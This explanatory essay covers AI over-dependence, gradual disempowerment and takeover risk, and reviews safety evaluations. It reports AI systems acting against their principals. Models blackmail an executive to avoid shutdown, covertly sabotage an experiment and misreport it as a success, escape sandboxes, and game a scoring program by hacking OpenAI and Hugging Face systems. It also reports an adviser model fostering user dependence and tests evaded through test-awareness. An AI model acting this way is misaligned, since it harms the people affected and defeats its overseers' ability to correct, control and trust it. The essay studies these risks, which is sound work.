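In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack. A university is complex, but a lecturer who misses a class can give it next week, whereas a nuclear reactor allows no such delay. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the two features together make failures difficult to understand or contain by looking at individual components. They add that anyone applying this to AI has to show which interactions matter in the particular case.

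Over-dependence would tighten the coupling by removing a form of slack, the experienced staff who can take over the work. Careful managers might still let these staff go to save money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system decides one benefit claim a day in each of a thousand offices. It errs once in 1,000 decisions, and each error costs 500, so an unchecked decision costs 0.5 on average. A check always finds the error but costs 1. Each office therefore gives up its checks, saving an average of 0.5 a day.

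If the offices use separate systems with unrelated faults, they make about one error a day between them. Ten errors on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years, so staff will almost always be free to correct mistakes. If all the offices instead use the same system, and it fails everywhere at once, there are no errors on 999 days out of 1,000, but all thousand decisions are wrong on the remaining day.

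The average is still one error a day, at a cost of 500. Sienicki and Sienicki note that, in general, dependence between losses can change the chance of many severe losses at once without changing the expected total. If the damage simply adds up, a thousand offices that fail together cost no more in the long run than a thousand that fail separately, and checking every decision still isn't worth the money.

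However, each error may do more damage when many happen at once. A thousand wrong decisions on one day could overwhelm the appeals staff, leave families without money for months and push the cost of each error well above 500. If that cost passed 1,000, checking every decision would save the public money. An office that pays only its own share of the cost may never see the full amount in its accounts.

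The shared system also makes checking far more valuable than any single office would calculate. Because the fault appears everywhere at once, one office that checks its decision can warn all the others. The check costs 1 a day and prevents an average loss of 500. But the office that checks gains only 0.5 of that, while the other 999 gain the remaining 499.5, so each office would prefer that another did the checking.

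A ministry could fix this problem by paying one office to keep checking. The argument that societies will become over-dependent is therefore weakest where somebody is responsible for the whole system and can order such a check, and stronger where the users are rival firms or separate countries that do not share warnings.

The calculation also assumes that a check will always cost 1. If the people who know how to assess a claim leave after ten years without practice, a check might cost 50, or nobody may be able to do it. A fault that the offices could once have corrected in a day would then last until someone rebuilt the old procedure. At a thousand errors a day, a fault costs 500,000 if it lasts one day and 50 million if it lasts a hundred. Regular checking would have kept the staff in practice, but that benefit does not appear in any office's daily figures.

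### An adviser that can only talk

The managers in the example stop checking of their own accord, but an AI system might also have an incentive to encourage them, even if it can only give advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this mathematically. It tests boxing, an old proposal for making AI safe by letting a system answer questions but giving it no means of acting, so that the user is free to ignore it.

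Adam Oberman, a researcher at McGill University in Montreal, argues that this freedom can shrink over the course of a relationship. His model tracks reliance, the share of a user's behaviour that follows the advice. At a reliance of 0.2, the user does what the adviser recommends one time in five and otherwise acts as they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from round to round according to a simple rule:

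new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + boost × (1 − old reliance)

The boost is high for messages that flatter the user or encourage dependence. It has less effect as reliance approaches 1, because less independent behaviour remains to be replaced. The decay is the rate at which people return to their own habits when the adviser stops encouraging them to rely on it.

The adviser in the model is rewarded for approval, much as a company might train a chatbot on its users' ratings. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it gets less approval at the time. But Oberman assumes that users who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. Building reliance therefore increases the adviser's total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

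In Oberman's worked example there is no decay, and approval one round later is worth 95 per cent as much as approval now. A message that builds dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises a new user's reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains from the first message over the remaining 14 rounds are worth 0.097, slightly less than the initial loss. In a session of 16 rounds they are worth 0.102, so the adviser's best strategy switches from plain answers to building dependence. With no limit on length, his formulas give 64 rounds of such messages, after which the user follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

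The adviser has no wish to rule anyone, and no single message need look dangerous. For that reason Oberman thinks a safety check at launch is of little use, since it measures reliance before the relationship has changed it. He examines two other safeguards:

- **A cap on reliance**, enforced from outside, limits how much control the user can lose from then on. It does not undo what has already happened, so a user who has sold the family business on the adviser's recommendation does not get it back.
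- **Regular memory wipes** remove the incentive to build dependence if the sessions are short enough. They also remove the continuity that makes a long-term adviser useful.

The model does not include the loss of users' skills, and neither safeguard restores a skill once it is lost. Oberman also doubts that a cap would hold across a whole society, because the officials enforcing it would be using such advisers too.

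Depending on a machine's advice is a problem even when the advice is good. A user with a reliance of 0.47 can be sure of acting on their own choice only 53 per cent of the time. If the advice turned bad, they could not resist it the other 47 per cent of the time.

The model shows that such an incentive is possible, not that real systems have it. The incentive disappears without the assumption that reliant users give higher ratings. Users in the model either obey the advice or ignore it, whereas a real person might use it to improve their own plan. The worked example also assumes that plain, helpful answers build no reliance. Yet Oberman gives the example of someone who stops checking an assistant's driving directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. Accuracy can therefore lead to dependence without any flattery, and an adviser trained never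 to manipulate people could still leave them unable to manage without it.

### The objection that people have always depended on tools

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine objected that a technology is not dangerous merely because it is indispensable and irreversible. In a reply published alongside Carr's essay, he replaced the word "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage about indispensable computers, and the passage read just as well. Printing also became so entangled with society that nobody could remove it, and Kelly said the same of writing and the alphabet. He believed these changes had left people better off.

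Kelly is right about the passage, which describes lock-in without showing that it does harm. The usual reply is that someone could always explain and repair older tools. Few readers could mend a printing press, but printers could, and when one press broke, the others still worked.

History does not fully support this reply. If Weizenbaum was right, governments in 1972 were using some large systems that nobody fully understood, and society did not collapse. Surgeons also used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a satisfactory explanation of how they work. They managed because they could see whether a patient was asleep, adjust the dose and choose another drug if one caused trouble. People can live with a tool that nobody can explain as long as they can tell when it is failing and have something else to use.

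Knowledge of how to repair a system is not enough if it is scattered or out of reach. Winner's specialists each understand a part, as the technicians do in Forster's story, so a repair requires them to find one another and work together before the damage is done. If a water system failed after the company's only expert had retired abroad, the taps would be dry even though someone still understood the system. Even engineers who knew exactly why a system had failed might need two years to build another.

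The reply is therefore more convincing if it covers substitutes as well as understanding. People who relied on older tools seldom lost both the ability to repair them and every alternative at once. AI could be different because even its developers may be unable to explain a fault. One system can also work in many trades, so a hospital, its suppliers and the neighbouring hospital might all lose the same assistant at the same time.

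AI also differs from printing in the kind of work it takes over. Printing put scribes out of business, but people still decided what a book should say and could recognise a bad one. An AI system that assesses benefit claims or sets the chemical doses for a city's water takes over the judgement people would need to notice its mistakes. If they stop exercising that judgement, they may lose the ability to tell when the system needs replacing, as well as the ability to replace it.

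## The case that dependence is how control would be lost

The directors of the imaginary water company kept every legal power over a system they could no longer do without. People who hold a third view of advanced AI think the directors had already begun to lose control, and that a whole society could lose it in the same way. They treat over-dependence and loss of control as earlier and later stages of one process. Some expect that process to end with machines seizing power once nobody can manage without them, some expect a general collapse, and others expect a prosperous world in which human wishes count for very little.

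### From easy targets to lost control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described such a process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected a slow decline, which might then turn into a sudden breakdown. He doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious system that surprised its makers and quickly overpowered everyone.

The decline starts with goals that are easy to measure. Software can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because each attempt either works or fails. It can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano thinks AI will widen this gap, since it can search through vast numbers of strategies for improving any measure people choose. A police force might tell its AI to make more people report feeling safe. The AI might do this at first by improving patrols,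 and later by hiding the force's failures.

For a while people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, choosing the measures would become too hard for human reasoning, so people would hand that job to AI as well and give it another measurable target. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

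The breakdown requires AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The argument for takeover already includes reasons to expect some such systems, and to expect them to behave well until a revolt seems worth the risk. Christiano adds that revolt becomes less risky for them as people grow more dependent. Suppose, with invented values, that such a system's present influence is worth 10 to it, a successful revolt would be worth 100, and a failed one would be worth nothing because people would shut it down. Revolt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. While people can still run banks, factories and barracks by hand, that chance might be 1 per cent, so the system behaves perfectly. After twenty years without practice, people would be less able to do without the system, and the chance might be 20 per cent. Revolt would then be worthwhile even though the system's goals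 had not changed.

Christiano thinks people would probably lose control during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems fail and others fail in response. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens. He thinks people are unlikely to withstand such a failure unless they have already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to reduce their dependence. They may never see the need, because a society that is good at stopping small failures early might not get a medium-sized one as a warning.

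He admits he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Even if it never did, people could lose control through the slow decline alone.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop that possibility. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
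2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than humans did.
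5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when a company uses its profits to obtain friendlier laws.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The most original part of the argument is about the influence that people have without trying. Even a government that no law restrains has to consider whether its troops would obey an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

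Their figures for the United States show how much the economy still depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. About 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. The two figures largely count the same money, since people spend the wages they earn. Firms supply coffee because people with wages will buy it. If AI did the work, most of those wages would stop, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would lose much of their say over what the economy produces.

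Firms would adopt AI because their rivals had done so. People would stop training for jobs they expected to lose, so some skills would disappear before machines had taken over the work. Rising wages might also falsely reassure people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

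Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They live on dividends or a state income in a booming economy that mostly serves AI operations. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a country that looks wealthy, because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. They also live under rules they can't understand without a machine's help.

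Culture could drift too. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could preserve such ideas without human believers. As an early sign, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. The example is modest, since people did the posting, but it shows that a pattern machines reproduce easily can spread without anyone planning it.

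Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy government tried to repair a damaged economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the burden would shift to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so it would need them less and have more power over them, as in states funded by oil. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

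People could start to lose control while they still hold all the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while wages still look healthy.

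Dependence does not inevitably lead to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, a country that couldn't get through a week without AI but could rebuild its old ministries and factories in ten years is dangerously dependent, though it has not lost control permanently.

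### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. She calls a risk decisive if an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity, causes the catastrophe. She calls it accumulative if many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock brings it down.

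A superintelligence would be a single source of harm with access to almost everything, and each gain would make its next one easier. Accumulative damage comes from many separate AI systems that each harm only some parts of society, but these harms worsen one another, and people gradually lose the ability to repair them.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made it hard to believe anything. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, crowds riot, governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

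Humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations and recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that none of those civilisations was as closely connected as today's world, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis quickly becoming global. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but since economies recovered, it does little to support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

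Her ending also differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the power stays on. Spare generators and trained engineers might stop a blackout from turning into a collapse, but they would do much less to help people whose government works smoothly and no longer needs its citizens.

### Would rival machines keep each other in check?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects competition to protect people. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that any single person is already almost powerless against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason why AI systems would unite against people either. He thinks American and Chinese systems are unlikely to collude, and that cheap copies of models such as DeepSeek's should spread ownership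 widely. The most likely result, in his view, is "checks and balances forever".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that competition between AI systems is enough for the argument to hold, even if they never collude, rebel or misunderstand their instructions. If one company lets its AI make deals without waiting for a manager, and another insists on approving each deal, the slower company loses business. Every owner therefore has a reason to withdraw from decisions, until hardly anyone is directing the systems, though they all still have owners. Mowshowitz says people would have to collude with one another to prevent this. He adds that checks and balances among AIs would not protect humans, just as those among humans do not keep monkeys alive.

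Mowshowitz is right about what Kulveit and colleagues claim, and most of Cowen's reply is aimed at a conspiracy they don't predict. But Cowen's lone individual is still a difficulty for their argument to some extent. Retired people do little paid work, and rich countries don't generally let them starve. They have savings and votes, and working relatives who would object. So economic usefulness can't be the only thing that protects people, at least while others remain useful. Nobody knows whether the protection would last if almost everyone were in the same position as retired people.

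### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the drift could happen but doubts that it would leave every human without power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is only a relative estimate. If the chance of the other outcomes were 20 per cent, it would imply a 2 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment with aligned AI.

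Davidson's main economic point is that if wages stopped, the money would go to the owners of capital, who are also human. In the United States, shareholders and other owners would receive the 60 per cent of GDP that now pays for labour. Governments could tax that income, along with any wages AI systems earned. People with money would still decide what was worth producing, including films and songs. As for the state, Davidson counts only dozens of people in control of the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could have honest, superintelligent advisers, so he doesn't see why they would let themselves lose power.

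Jan Kulveit and two of his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments. Kulveit said that much depends on what "alignment" means. He meant AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks people could lose power even with such AI. Formal ownership might come to give people little control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

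Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power imperceptibly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. The history therefore fits a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere better than a gradual loss of power.

David Duvenaud argued that people who live on investments are more exposed than people who work, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, the companies likely to gain most. A commenter pointed out that these limits on investing would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the limits would concentrate wealth among the few humans allowed to invest, which supports his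 view of the danger.

David Krueger suggested that powerful people might give up control knowingly. Someone could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would feel pressure to accept the same bargain to keep up. His main objection, however, was that safe AI might perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would stop people from using it, even if researchers knew how to build it. Krueger thereby concedes part of Davidson's point, because the AI in use would then be misaligned.

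Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so blunter systems sell badly. People who see the problem are reluctant to found AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought changes that large were unlikely.

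### Whom the machines obey

Davidson is more worried that a few people will stay in charge. If AI systems obey, the danger depends on whom they obey. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to hold the streets, clerks to run the ministries and technicians to keep the power on, and any of these people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same restraint, writing that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces. Obedient machines could remove that restraint by doing these jobs instead.

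A president could begin an AI-enabled coup by ordering that the army's AI systems obey the president rather than the law. Engineers at a company could begin one by secretly making a system loyal to their chief executive, if the armed forces then bought it. A small group of officials and executives could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Each of these plots would be more likely to succeed if the systems were better aligned with the plotters' wishes.

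Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting it. Davidson finds the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe much more convincing if it disempowers most people while those who own capital and control AI keep their influence. Letting markets and competition continue would be enough; the owners would not need to break any law or even want to rule. A citizen with no shares and no public office would be in nearly the same position as if nobody were in charge.

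The difference matters more for choosing a remedy, because protecting against one danger can worsen the other. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. A country could try to avoid both by building systems that refuse unlawful orders and require several offices to agree to the most important orders. That would work only as long as the people in those offices understood what they were agreeing to.

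A coup leader who had replaced the army with AI would have no soldiers left to use against the AI. If the systems then proved to be misaligned, the human coup could turn into a machine takeover.

### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual accounts treat the public as onlookers. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse. Both accounts leave out negative feedback, which slows a process down, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Yet new machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s.

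People also respond to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast can also frighten people into preventing what it predicts. In what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how AI develops, possibly before such AI exists. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

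His criticism is somewhat too sweeping. Kasirzadeh's sketch of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues explain why regulation and redistribution might backfire, and suggest that AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grew. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would be badly aimed. Still, none of them measures whether resistance would be weaker than the pressure to adopt AI, which is the point in dispute.

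Jedlička's examples don't settle it either. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks, and that some paths may end in disempowerment. His history makes an unopposed slide into disempowerment look unlikely, but a country could still get there after decades of strikes and riots.

The timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength. A strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and a mutiny threatens a government only while the government needs the soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence because institutions need them, people will be best able to resist before most of them feel any harm.

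### Could people agree to keep control?

Much of the disagreement is about whether people could use obedient AI systems to coordinate and keep control. Davidson thinks they probably could, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would without major changes to their institutions.

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether officers must approve every important decision by military AI. In this example, with invented values, each country gets 10 if both keep human approval and 6 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that country gets 12 because its forces act faster, and the other gets 4. Each country gains 2 by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and get 6 instead of the 10 they could have had.

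A treaty could change this. If a country caught cheating lost 5, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 40 per cent. Davidson notes that the contest is also likely to be repeated, which makes cooperation easier. A country that cheats this year gains 2, but if its rival responds by dropping approval too, it gets 6 instead of 10 in every later year. Repetition doesn't deter cheating if a single year's advantage is enough to win for good.

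AI that obeys its users could help with the treaty by watching for violations, drafting terms and warning both governments of what they stand to lose. But Davidson himself notes that one country's AI might have to inspect all of a rival AI's code and training data to check that it will keep an agreement. The rival country will refuse to let in a system it hasn't been able to check either. Krueger adds that even countries that both want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

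The warnings may not arrive, or may not help. A commenter asked Davidson why political leaders with access to good advisers so often choose bad ones. Obedient AI makes this worse in one respect, because it will stop raising a subject when told to. Davidson's argument therefore requires more than alignment in the sense of doing what users want. The systems must also tell people things they don't want to hear, and people must keep using them when they do.

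Davidson thinks there will be time to deal with these problems as they appear. Because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it has begun, and they will have more powerful AI to help them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Even prompt agreement might come too late if, as at the water company, nobody was left who could do the work by hand.

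## Whether AI systems pursue aims against people's wishes

Takeover, unlike over-dependence, requires AI systems to act against people's wishes, so evidence that they do so mainly concerns takeover. In early 2025, almost all of this evidence came from tests in invented settings. By late 2026, it also included AI agents breaking into a real company's computers.

### Blackmail in an invented company

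"Agentic Misalignment", a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked in a simulated company where, VentureBeat reported, it could read the company's email and act on its own. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have killed someone.

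These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' choices, and they said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, according to Fortune (2025). They were worried that models from competing companies behaved so similarly, which suggested a problem with the technology rather than with one company's methods. But the models had also learned from much the same text, including decades of stories about computers that resist being switched off.

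Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail. They looked for new kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one scenario, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company objects to an experiment because it would weaken a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts what it can post.

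Each of 12 models faced this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 hid something once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered 13 times and told the team each time.

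Twenty runs are too few to show that a model is safe. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 16 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For Gemini, with 11 hidden cases, the range for the true rate is 34 to 74 per cent. Lynch and colleagues had also refined the scenario using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have led other models to misbehave.

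Disobedience isn't always the worse outcome. In another of their scenarios, the founder of a failing start-up wants to hide from his investors that he paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors his misleading figure and then removed the payment from the records. In another, it warned them not to trust the figure, although he had told it to stop. The second run is the misaligned one by the usual definition, but the investors would surely prefer it. Secrecy matters more than disobedience to the risk of takeover, because people can correct an agent that objects openly.

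### Goals or role-play

The main objection to such tests is that the model may only be finishing a story. Language models learn by predicting human writing, and an email about a shutdown next to one about an affair looks like the start of a thriller. If the model blackmails someone because that fits the plot, the test has not revealed a goal that the model would pursue elsewhere. Anthropic itself suggested in 2025 that earlier Claude models may have recognised tests as fiction and "played along", as Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*.

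Researchers can partly check this by comparing the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test with the other runs. If role-play were the explanation, misconduct should be more common when the model suspects a test. In the 2025 study it was much rarer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it said it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it said the situation was real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also behaved unusually well once it had noticed a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved much the same either way, with hidden sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and 4 of the other 8.

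On these numbers, tests are at least as likely to understate misconduct as to exaggerate it. But the numbers don't settle the dispute, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and a model that writes "this is real" may be playing a character in a story.

Some evidence comes from conduct that no researcher scripted. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It may have been imitating the many angry programmers in its training data. If so, the attack is just as bad for the maintainer, but it is weaker evidence that a takeover is likely. An agent that imitates a resentful programmer in one job may be helpful in the next, while a takeover would require an aim that lasts for months and stays much the same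 from job to job.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026 as a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly copies of a research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access, but they got past the controls that isolated them, began exchanging messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed these actions.

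Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to get the answer to any task. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so days of hacking did nothing for their scores. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up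 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Some agents then stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This fits the argument that a machine will seek power as a means to almost any goal, since the goal here was only a test score. It also counts against the idea that misconduct is harmless play-acting. The agents knew they were in a test, but some wrote that Hugging Face was a real outside company and that attacking it was arguably unauthorised, and then carried on.

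The incident is much weaker evidence of a lasting aim to rule anyone. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the scoring program. Some read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

That exchange shows why a group can behave worse than its typical member. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one agent in a thousand would start an unauthorised message board. Among 1,200 agents, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one would start a board, which the others could then join. Testing each agent alone would probably miss this group effect.

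OpenAI's own failures contributed a great deal. It had left out safeguards that its customers' systems have, and later found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It estimates that its existing monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access, but the company did not uncover the full activity until 19 July. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly take this as support for their view that ordinary engineering precautions work, though it gives little support to their expectation that companies will use them in time.

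The outside investigators had data for only one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. Nobody knows how common such incidents are. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that other companies admitted to misaligned conduct of their own after the attack, and that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". The allegation is untested, and even if it is true, the rate of such incidents depends on the total number of agent runs.

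### What the newest assessments conclude

Several months before the attack, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

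METR disclosed that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its report may therefore be somewhat more favorable to the companies than a fully independent inspection would have been.

Anthropic has become less confident about its own models. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In August the company raised its estimate to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said recent incidents had made it less certain. Neither rating comes with a number, so nobody can tell how much the estimated risk rose.

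The rating was still "low" in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened enclosure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used passwords or files from outside the enclosure in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

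That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested. Such suspicion could make a passed test much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and that a harmless model passes a test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 1 per cent. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use, and therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and studies of the model's inner workings.

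In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating. But he notes that the model is better than its predecessors at acting covertly, and that Anthropic argues for each model's safety by describing what has changed since the last one. He fears that this approach can let a safety argument stay in use after it has stopped being valid, because each change looks too small to overturn it.

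### Which abilities exist

A takeover would require agents to carry out long plans, work together in large numbers, break into computer systems and stay hidden. They would also need to get physical work done by controlling robots or people.

Progress has been fastest in software. In late 2026 the leading models often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. According to a METR assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Large teams of agents also work when people set them up on purpose. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* describes an experiment in which more than a thousand agents built an operating system with an installer and a user interface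 in eight days.

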